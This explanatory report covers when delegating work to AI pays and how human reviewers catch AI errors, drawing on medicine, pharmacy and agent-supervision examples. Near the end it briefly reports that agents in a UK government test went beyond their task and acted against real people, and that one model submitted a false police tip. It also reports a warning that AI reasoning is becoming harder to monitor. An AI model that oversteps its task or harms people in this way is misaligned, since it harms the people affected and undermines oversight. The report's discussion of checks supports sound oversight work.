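But the merge rate could hardly have risen, because the developers who switched were already merging about 95% of their changes in the week before an upgrade. In a sample from the suspension study, authors merged 95% of the changes themselves, usually without anyone else's approval, so a merge mostly shows that the author was satisfied. Project maintainers can be stricter. According to METR's *Notes*, they would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified.

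Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. Developers who used Fable 5 before its suspension named it in 82% of their changes then, but in only 27% after it came back. Many of them apparently didn't need it for most of their work, though speed and usage limits may have mattered too.

### Evidence from other work

There is little comparable evidence on long projects outside ordinary software development. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports on two days of industry trials in which engineers with an agent did not complete more tasks, finish them faster or produce programs that worked better. The agent did worst on the tasks most like the researchers' earlier benchmark, where they had expected it to do best. Inexperience seems to have been a major factor, unlike in METR's first trial, and the gap in code quality narrowed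 from the first day to the second.

Hua cites an experiment by Merali on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed by about 8%. In METR's pilot, people needed 45% less time with one model than with another released four months earlier. The gain from a better model depends on the task, and a furniture project is probably closer to consulting than to speeding up a script.

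### When delegating a task pays

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) finds that experienced developers tend to plan before an agent starts, validate all its output, and consider agents suitable for straightforward, well-described tasks but not complex ones. That preference makes sense if the output of complex tasks takes longer to check.

Suppose a person could do a task in time H. If they delegate it, they spend time c on briefing the AI and time v on checking the result. The AI succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person notices and does the whole task themselves. On average, the task takes the person:

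expected time = c + v + (1 − p)H

Delegating saves time if this is less than H, which means that:

p > (c + v) / H

For example, the account manager could write a progress report for the dentists in 60 minutes. Briefing an AI takes 5 minutes and checking the report takes 10, so delegating saves time if the AI succeeds in more than 25% of attempts. Planning the furniture for the treatment rooms would take the account manager 600 minutes. Briefing the AI takes 60 minutes and checking the plan takes 240, because the account manager has to compare every measurement with the floor plan and every price with the supplier's terms. Delegating the plan saves time only if the AI succeeds in more than 50% of attempts.

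With an AI that succeeds on exactly half of its attempts, the report takes the account manager 45 minutes on average instead of 60. The furniture plan takes 600 minutes on average, the same as without AI. Even an AI that never failed would save only half the time on the plan, because briefing and checking would still take 300 minutes.

The threshold is higher for the plan because checking takes up a larger share of the work, not because the plan is long. If a program could confirm the measurements and prices, reducing the check to 30 minutes, the threshold would fall to 15%, lower than for the report. Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun had this advantage because it could be checked with existing tests.

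Without such a program, long tasks are harder to check than short ones, and AI is also less likely to complete them. OpenAI estimated a 35% success rate for its own four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026. At that rate, delegating a six-hour task saves time on average only if briefing and checking take less than about two hours.

The formula assumes that nothing in a failed attempt can be used. If the account manager could repair a failed furniture plan in half the time it takes to make a new one, delegating would take no longer than doing the work without the AI, even if the AI failed every time (60 + 240 + 300 = 600). This may partly explain why OpenAI's researchers find agents useful at fairly low success rates. But repairs can also take longer than starting again, as they did for the developer who lost an hour before deleting the AI's code.

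The formula also leaves out the AI's working time, which is reasonable if the person can do something else meanwhile. In METR's first trial, Denicola had to work on one task at a time. He thinks he would have got more done by running agents on all nine of his AI tasks at once and reviewing each in turn.

### Failures that nobody notices

So far the person has caught every failure. Suppose instead that the check catches a share d of them, and that each one it misses costs L, measured in working time so that it can go in the same sum. The expected cost becomes:

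expected cost = c + v + (1 − p)[dH + (1 − d)L]

Delegating now pays if:

p > 1 − (H − c − v) / [dH + (1 − d)L]

This table gives the success rate the AI needs in the two examples. The last two columns assume the account manager catches 80% of failures.

| Task | All failures caught | A missed failure costs 10 hours | A missed failure costs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress report (1 hour) | 25% | 73% | 96% |
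| Furniture plan (10 hours) | 50% | 50% | 82% |

Missed failures raise the success rate needed to save time much more for the short task. Delegating the report saves at most 45 minutes, so even a small chance of losing 100 hours can outweigh the benefit, while delegating the plan can save five hours. People who give AI their short tasks because these seem safe should therefore consider how much harm a missed mistake would do. In the extreme case of a drug dose, checking takes as long as the task, so delegating saves no time at any success rate.

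However, the formula leaves out mistakes in the person's own work. Suppose the AI gets 90% of progress reports right and the account manager catches 80% of its failures, so that 2% of the reports go out with a serious mistake. If the firm loses 100 hours to each mistake, delegating takes about 140 minutes per report on average, compared with an hour to write one. But if the account manager also makes a serious mistake in 2% of the reports they write, their own reports take an average of 180 minutes each. Delegating then takes about 150 minutes, including the risk of mistakes in the reports they redo, so it is the better choice. A firm can't tell whether AI is too risky for a job until it knows how often its own staff get that job wrong.

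### OpenAI's estimates for professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The main results cover 220 of these tasks. Experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional on 47.6% of tasks. All the models did better on tasks of under two hours than on longer ones.

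Professionals took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review the AI's version. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the professional reviews the AI's work and redoes the task unless the AI's version is better than a person's. Their calculation uses the first formula above, replacing briefing time with the model's working time. The table shows the resulting speedup over a professional working alone.

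| Model | Rated better than the professional | Ignoring review and failures | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the professionals, but its advantage shrinks to 12% after counting the time spent reviewing and fixing its work. A model needs a success rate of about 28% to break even on time. GPT-4o's rate is well below that, so using it would have wasted time.

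The last column assumes that the professional keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, and that each attempt has the same chance of success. That is probably too optimistic for GPT-5, because METR found that a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again. But a professional can improve the instructions after seeing what went wrong, and would probably get faster at reviewing.

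The standard for success is also stricter than many employers would need. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. They rated only about 29% of the losing versions bad or catastrophic. So at most 18% of all GPT-5's work was unfit for use, and a firm that accepted the rest would be about 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it.

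Briefing has the opposite effect. The tasks came with complete written instructions, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't count the time it takes to write them. If a professional spent an hour writing the instructions, GPT-5's 12% advantage would become a loss of about 4%. Shortening the instructions isn't a good solution, because GPT-5 did worse in a separate test with instructions less than half as long.

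These four models are more than a year old, and a current model would succeed more often. At a success rate of 80%, with the same review time, the first method would be about twice as fast as a professional alone. Even a model that always succeeded would be only about 3.6 times as fast, because each task would still need 109 minutes of review. Beyond that point, faster checking would save more time than a better model.

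Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing versions as catastrophic, which is just under 2% of all its work. If reviewers missed half of those, the 12% advantage would disappear once each missed mistake did harm equivalent to losing more than about 90 hours of work. A wrong diagnosis could easily do more harm than that.

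## How well people catch AI errors

In the last section's example, the account manager caught 80% of the AI's failures, but a real reviewer may catch far fewer. In experiments, people usually do better with AI than without it, but on average people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI is the better one, this means that its reviewers change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

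### How errors get past a reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can affect where people look as well as what they conclude. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when software marked likely polyps on the screen. That saves effort if the software finds every polyp, but the doctor may never look at one the software misses.

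A careful check can also miss some wrong answers. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, who had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model identified an antibiotic as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis. A doctor reading its conclusion would have found a reasonable hypothesis and genuine test results. The patient needed to be asked what they had swallowed, and a missing question is hard to notice by checking what is on the page. GPT-4's advice about the clothing company misled consultants in a similar way, because its figures were correct.

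Errors can be harder to catch when they are rare. Suppose a pharmacist checks 200 AI-calculated drug doses per shift. If 1 in 100 is wrong, there are about two errors to find each shift. If a better model gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, there is about one error every five shifts, and the pharmacist's attention will probably drift long before it appears.

Time pressure makes errors harder to catch. A pharmacist would need nearly seven hours to redo 200 two-minute calculations. If the hospital allows 30 seconds per dose, checking them takes 100 minutes, but the pharmacist can judge only whether each number looks about right. They might notice a tenfold overdose but would not notice a dose based on a child's weight from last year. A pharmacist who has not worked out a dose by hand for years may also have lost the sense of what looks right.

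### When overruling the AI lowers accuracy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. Most of the AI systems were older kinds, such as image classifiers, so the results are out of date for current models.

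The review reports its results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they scored 0.23 below the better of people alone and AI alone, and the results of this second comparison varied a great deal.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
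|---|---|
| All | -0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | -0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 |
| AI better alone | -0.54 |
| People better alone | +0.46 |

The gain for creating content could be due to chance, because it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between that gain and the loss on decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two.

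A little of the overall loss may be an artefact. The higher of two measured scores tends to be inflated by luck, so using it as the standard is slightly too strict. Managers also can't simply adopt this standard, since they would first have to test their staff and the AI separately to learn which was better.

Two results in the review show how much catching AI errors depends on the reviewer. Both tasks used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy.

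| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI gets 27 of every 100 hotel reviews wrong. The final score was four points below the AI's, so for every 100 reviews, people must have changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They were barely better than chance at the task themselves, so they had little basis for deciding when to disagree with the AI. In the bird task, people corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or 63%, and more if they also changed some right answers to wrong ones.

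The same reasoning works for any review. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Then:

final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Review raises accuracy only if:

c / f > a / (1 − a)

To avoid lowering overall accuracy, someone reviewing an AI that is right 73% of the time must be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right answer to a wrong one. The required ratio is 9 at 90% accuracy and 99 at 99%. At 99%, even a reviewer who corrects every error lowers overall accuracy if they make more than about 1% of the right answers wrong.

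When the person is better than the AI at the task, the danger is accepting too many of its answers. Someone who agreed with the AI about every bird would have scored 73%, eight percentage points lower than people scored without it. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether they or the AI is better on each case, but cases that look alike to a person can differ in how hard they are for AI.

Accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, though one is often worse than the other. When the pharmacist queries a correct dose, somebody spends two minutes recalculating it, whereas a missed tenfold overdose may kill a child. A hospital could reasonably accept many needless queries to catch one overdose, provided somebody recalculates each queried dose instead of just replacing the AI's number with the pharmacist's guess.

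### Newer experiments with generative AI

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from a self-updating review by the same three researchers. As of 26 October 2026, the review covered 420 papers on generative AI. Almost none of them were in the 2024 review, but the pattern is the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The confidence interval for the shortfall (-0.52 to -0.18) overlaps with the 2024 interval (-0.39 to -0.07), so this doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI.

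The shortfall is less certain than the gain, because only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, while 451 measured the gain over people. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The gain is also uncertain, because smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

AI agents did nearly all the work of finding papers and extracting numbers. When an agent built on a different company's model rechecked samples of 30 papers, it agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of the same size themselves and call this a sanity check. They accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now at least a year old.

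The gain over people working alone was larger when the AI was stronger than the people. That makes sense, since better advice helps more, even when people ignore some of it. Participants from crowdwork sites, where people do small online tasks for pay, gained less than other participants. Experiments that rely on them may therefore understate what professionals would gain.

### Diagnosing very hard cases

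In medicine, an AI can be far ahead of the person reviewing its work. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients in steps, deciding what to ask and which tests to order. Medical AI usually examines all the symptoms, test results and scans at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

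In a 2025 version of the study, Nori and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulations. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked a specific question or given a specific test order. In MAI-DxO, one model plays five roles, including one that keeps a ranked list of possible diseases and one that looks for evidence against the top-ranked disease.

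EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results from Science.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard, with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| Very hard, without references | 83% | 22% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

(MAI-DxO has a single score on the hard cases. Only the physicians' resources differ between the first two rows.)

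These scores come from doctors and AI working separately, so they don't measure how well a doctor would review the AI's diagnoses, but they suggest why it would be difficult. Suppose a generalist reviews MAI-DxO's diagnoses for 100 of the hard cases, of which 83 are right and 17 are wrong. The doctor rejects 8 of the wrong diagnoses and 8 of the right ones. For each wrong diagnosis they reject, the doctor must also find the correct one. At the 36% rate that physicians managed with references, they would find about 3 of the 8. The final score would be 83 − 8 + 3 = 78, five points lower than with no review, even though this doctor is nearly five times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one.

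The example assumes that the doctor replaces every diagnosis they reject. If the doctor instead ordered another test or asked a specialist, the same suspicions could raise accuracy.

The simulation also leaves out much of what doctors do. The patient who drank hand sanitiser admitted it as soon as MAI-DxO asked, which a real patient might not do. In the 2025 version, every patient had something seriously wrong, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. A system tested only on such patients could score 83% and still wrongly diagnose a rare disease in half of healthy people. The scoring also did not account for patients' discomfort, waiting times or whether the nearest hospital could do the test.

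The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage. In the 2025 version, they were 21 generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists, and they could not use a search engine or consult a colleague. The Science study allowed reference materials in one condition but still compared the AI with individual doctors. According to EconoTimes, the study did not establish whether using MAI-DxO would improve treatment or patients' health.

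Evidence from real patients supports the same conclusion, though. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on an April study in *Science* that included cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. The researchers graded its diagnoses at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission. These patients had already been treated, so the AI's mistakes could not harm them.

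Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. The physicians will assess the patients independently, so this comparison wouldn't measure how well they correct the AI either.

### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

Reviewers can also get worse at a task because AI usually does part of it for them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known evidence, a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four colonoscopy centres in Poland. The centres introduced software that marks likely polyps, but doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In these unassisted procedures, doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% of the time in the three months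 after.

All 19 doctors were experienced, and the measure matters to patients. But the study did not randomly assign which procedures went without AI, and it covered 1,443 procedures in a single country. Differences between the patients seen before and after the change, or the time of year, may have contributed to the fall. The fall could plausibly be as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5.

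Pedersen and colleagues found no such loss in Norway. In their trial, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
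| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Most of the gain that seemed to remain afterwards disappeared when the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few procedures in the last phase. The customer support workers, by contrast, kept some of their speed during outages. A box on a screen may be harder to learn from than a suggested reply, because it shows only where to look, while the reply shows how to phrase an answer.

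For the experienced doctors, neither change was statistically significant, but the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. Its confidence interval for these doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using the software in other procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. If they are right, a hospital's main concern would be the software failing while its doctors are used to having it.

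Colonoscopy software only flags possible abnormalities, and the doctor still has to examine the whole bowel. An AI that made the entire diagnosis would give doctors less practice, so these results may understate how much skill they would lose by delegating more.

### What helps reviewers

Evidence is mixed on whether it helps for the AI to explain its answers. In the 2024 review, neither explanations nor a statement of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In *AutoAnalysis*, however, people improved more over working alone when the AI explained itself.

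That gain could occur even if explanations led people to catch fewer of the AI's errors. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right. Without explanations, a reviewer changes 16 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 10 wrong ones, for a score of 74. With explanations, the reviewer trusts the AI more, changes only 4 right answers to wrong ones and corrects only 4 wrong ones, for a score of 80. Accuracy rises by six points, but 16 of the AI's errors get through instead of 10. That is an improvement for routine emails but might be a disaster for drug doses, and an experiment that reports only overall accuracy would not reveal the increase in missed errors.

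Dividing the work looks more promising than having a person review all of it. For the dental practice, a program could compare the furniture's measurements with the floor plan while the account manager judges whether the waiting room feels less clinical. Only 3 of the experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22 over the better of the person or the AI alone, but with so few results the true effect could have been a loss. Vaccaro and colleagues now find that some division of labour is associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with the better of the person or the AI alone. They warn that this doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the better results, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways, and they tested many factors without correcting for the number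 of tests.

Reviewers also do better if they can work out the answer themselves. Physicians in the Science study scored 14 percentage points higher with reference materials than without. They weren't reviewing AI output in that comparison, but the 2024 review found gains from combining people with AI where the people were stronger, so improving reviewers' own accuracy should also help them catch AI errors.

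Another option is to remove errors before the reviewer sees them. In the 2025 tests, Nori and colleagues found that MAI-DxO's roles raised the accuracy of the underlying models by an average of 11 percentage points, although o3, already the strongest, gained only about three. The system was more likely than o3 alone to look for evidence against its initial hypothesis. But the remaining errors are rarer, so a tired reviewer can miss them more easily.

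Automatic warnings can direct attention to likely errors, but they have to be accurate. Some doctors in Norway found the colonoscopy software's sound disturbing, and its false markings could be exhausting.

A hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch AI errors by planting known errors in the work they check, then removing any they miss before the doses reach a patient. If a pharmacist catches 16 of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate is 80%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, since a pharmacist who spots every misplaced decimal point may still miss a dose based on an outdated weight. Planted errors also give the pharmacist something to find on days when the AI makes no mistakes.

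## Where to place human checks in high-stakes work

A hospital that knows roughly how many AI errors its pharmacists catch must also decide when they should check. An hour of a pharmacist's time usually prevents more harm just before an irreversible step than at the end of the job. As programmers gain experience with AI agents, they approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. European law will require human oversight of high-risk AI from December 2027, but a reviewer who lacks the time or knowledge to judge each case may not protect anyone.

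### Points at which a person can step in

Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026), written for heads of corporate security, recommends thinking of an AI system as a very new, very junior person. Before giving it consequential work, a manager should decide when a newcomer would have to stop and check, and what they would have to show.

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to update the table of children's doses that its wards use. The agent has to compare the table with new national guidance, rewrite the entries that have changed, load the new table into the prescribing software and write instructions for staff.

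The hospital can step in before any work starts, by deciding whether to delegate the job at all. At this point it has only a description of the task and any record of how the AI and its own staff do on similar work. It can't catch particular errors yet, but it can keep AI away from work where errors would be too hard to catch. To get good evidence, the hospital may have to test the AI on some 300 cases, but it can use the result every time it repeats the job. It can also delegate only part of the work. For example, the AI could find the entries that have changed, while a pharmacist decides what should replace a withdrawn medicine.

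Agreeing on the goal and plan takes much less time, perhaps ten minutes to read a page. The pharmacist sees which guidance the agent intends to use, which patients the table will cover and what the agent has assumed. They might notice that it has picked last year's edition or left out premature babies, but they can't catch errors it makes later, such as a misplaced decimal point. Misunderstandings about the task seem to be common. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use, the most frequent reason for interrupting Claude Code was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Reviewing the plan might have brought up some of these issues earlier.

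A review partway through lets the pharmacist check some of the work before the rest depends on it. The best place for this review is after a stage whose output is short and used by many later stages, such as the list of medicines whose doses have changed. A missing medicine is easier to notice in a one-page list than in a finished table of 600 entries. The pharmacist needs time to read the output and get back into the details of the job, and the agent may have to wait.

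Before an agent takes an irreversible action, the person approving it should see what the agent is about to do. For the dosing table, they should see the old and new entries side by side, with the source of each change. This check is the last chance to catch earlier errors before they do harm, and it also catches actions the agent has no authority to take. Careful approval takes time, but an agent should rarely need it. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions would ask for approval four times. A hospital should define "irreversible" more broadly, though, to include actions that can do permanent harm before someone undoes them. For example, children may receive wrong doses before staff restore the old dosing table, even though restoring it takes only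 a minute.

Sampling finished work suits short, frequent tasks whose mistakes are easy to correct. The reviewer usually sees the work after it has gone out, so the check mainly protects later customers. Suppose the furniture firm's agent sends 1,000 emails a week and someone reads 50 of them. If 2% contain a mistake, the reader has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. If a software change raises the rate to 10%, the chance is over 99%. Sampling is therefore a good way to notice that mistakes have become common, but it is likely to miss a rare disaster.

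### Stopping a task that is already running

A person can also stop an agent mid-task, using a live record of its actions or alerts from software that detects unusual ones. They can catch an agent that keeps repeating a failed step, runs up a large bill or opens patient records it doesn't need. But a subtly wrong dose would look like normal work. Watching all day is expensive, and stopping the agent can leave a job half done. A table that mixes old and new doses might be more dangerous than either version, so the hospital also needs a quick way to restore the old table.

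In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called for an "emergency brake" that would let someone with the authority pause or shut down a model at any time. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular code, but companies can't trace a model's behaviour to its training data or weights. He therefore wants companies to assume that any advanced model could be compromised, and to use controls outside the model to limit what it can access and do. He compares models to employees with access to important systems, who can make mistakes or fall victim to an attacker without meaning any harm.

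Several of Nadella's seven principles concern human checks. No model should check its own work, audits should not depend on the model under review, and every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read. Microsoft sells security software and so has an interest in companies taking this advice, but companies already apply similar checks to powerful employees. Microsoft has also drafted a 37-page code of conduct for its own models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code emphasises human control and is meant to guide the models' development from 2027.

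An emergency brake on an AI agent works only if someone uses it in time. In Anthropic's study, half of Claude Code's turns (the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop) lasted no more than about 45 seconds. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) mentions an Anthropic model that submitted a false tip in a police homicide case. Stopping the model a minute later would not have recalled the tip. An approval step is safer when people are unavailable, because an agent that needs a pharmacist's approval waits until the pharmacist returns from lunch, while an agent with only a brake carries on.

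Live monitoring is still useful for problems that nobody planned for. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that agents in one of its security tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, and before resuming them it tightened limits on the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Reviewers can rely less than they used to on the reasoning that models write out, as the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns.

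### When a check is worth its cost

Every check takes time that the reviewer could spend on another one. A check is worth adding if:

e × d × L > k

Here e is the chance that the work contains an error at that point, d is the chance that the check catches it, and k is the cost of the check, including the reviewer's time, delays and false alarms. L is the loss avoided by catching the error there, which is the harm it would have done minus the cost of fixing it. If a later check would catch the same error anyway, the earlier one saves only some rework.

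Suppose 5% of an agent's customer emails contain a mistake, and a person who reads each email for a minute would catch 80% of the mistakes. If the usual mistake is a wrong delivery day, which takes a five-minute email to correct, checking an email takes one minute but saves an average of only 0.05 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.2 minutes. The firm should read a sample instead, but it should still read every email that promises a refund if a mistake in one would take more than 25 minutes to correct.

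Suppose 1% of drug doses are wrong, and a pharmacist who redoes the two-minute calculation catches 80% of the errors. The pharmacist then spends an average of 250 minutes, or just over four hours, checking doses for each error caught. The check is worth it if preventing an error is worth more than that time. Nobody can put a fair figure on harm to a child, but preventing it is worth far more than four hours of work.

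The rule is harder to use when errors are very rare and the loss is enormous, because nobody knows the error rate. The hospital can instead calculate how rare errors would have to be for the check not to be worthwhile. If it valued a fatal overdose at 10,000 hours of work, the two-minute check would be worthwhile if at least about one dose in 240,000 contained a fatal error. A test of 300 cases is far too small to show whether errors are rarer than that. Averages can also mislead an organisation that could not survive the loss, which should be willing to spend more time on checks than the rule suggests.

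### A ten-stage example

Suppose updating the dosing table takes ten stages, and the agent has a 5% chance of making a mistake in each. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The new table goes live on the wards after stage 8. In the last two stages, the agent writes the instructions for staff and files a record of the changes.

If a pharmacist reviews everything after stage 10 and catches 80% of mistakes, about 90% of finished jobs will be free of mistakes. A manager who looked only at the finished files would think the review was working well. But 34% of the tables would have gone live with a mistake (1 − 0.95^8), because the review came two stages too late.

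This table compares other arrangements, and shows what happens if each review catches only half of the mistakes.

| Reviews | Tables that go live with a mistake, if each review catches 80% | If each review catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| After stage 10 only | 34% | 34% |
| Before going live only | 8% | 18% |
| Halfway (after stage 5) and before going live | 4% | 13% |
| Two separate reviews before going live | 2% | 10% |

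With one review before going live, the chance that a stage contains a mistake the pharmacist misses is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%, so the chance of at least one missed mistake across the eight stages is 1 − 0.99^8. With a halfway review as well, a mistake in the first five stages has to get past both reviews. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.2% per stage, so the chance of at least one missed mistake falls to 1 − (0.998^5 × 0.99^3).

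Moving the single review forward by two stages makes the biggest difference, keeping about 26 in every 100 tables from going live with a mistake without taking more of the pharmacist's time. Adding the halfway review prevents about 4 more. If that review takes an hour, it is worth adding under the rule when a faulty table would do more harm than losing about 26 hours of work. A dosing table for sick children easily meets that standard, but a colour chart for waiting-room chairs probably doesn't.

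Two reviews just before going live (last row) do better than one halfway and one later because both cover all eight stages. But in about 18 of every 100 runs, a halfway review finds a mistake before the agent has built stages 6 to 8 on it. It also gives the pharmacist less to read at once, which may help them catch more.

A review after stage 10 can also be worth doing. It can catch mistakes in the staff instructions and might get a faulty table withdrawn after two days instead of two months.

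All these figures assume that mistakes are equally likely at every stage and equally harmful, and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. They also assume that the agent never corrects its own mistakes and that fixing one doesn't create another. If early mistakes lead to later ones, as Sinha and colleagues found in some models, the halfway review is worth more than the table shows.

The most doubtful assumption is that the second review is as likely to catch mistakes the first one missed as it is to catch any others. Two pharmacists with the same training may overlook the same things, and one pharmacist who reviews the work twice is even more likely to. If the second review never caught what the first had missed, 8% of tables would go live with a mistake, the same as with one review. The hospital could reduce this risk by giving the reviewers different jobs. One could compare the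 entries with the guidance while the other works out doses for ten imaginary patients.

### How users supervise agents

Anthropic studied how people supervise agents when nobody tells them how to. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it for all actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%.

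Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead describes experienced users as giving agents more freedom without intervening much more often.

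The figures can't show that experienced users object more often overall. Someone who approves each action can object by refusing one, so they presumably have less need to interrupt. When that person switches to automatic approval, an interruption may replace a refusal. Anthropic also didn't measure how many errors either kind of supervision caught, which would matter most for high-stakes work.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times it stopped itself, 35% were to offer a choice of approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. These stops are useful, but a model can only ask about problems it detects.

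Across the wider range of agents that use Anthropic's models, Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the drop is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. That is a good reason to choose a few points for human review in advance, since otherwise supervision shrinks as the work becomes harder to check.

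Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, because that would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it would benefit if regulators followed this advice. But the advice fits the example of a pharmacist whose attention drifts because nearly every dose is right, and an agent that asks for approval 500 times would probably have the same effect. The evidence is weaker for fields outside programming. Programmers can run code before releasing it, so letting an agent continue and correcting it later is often safe. Anthropic acknowledges that people may change their habits more slowly, or differently, where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

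### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. The article specifically mentions that they should remain aware of automation bias.

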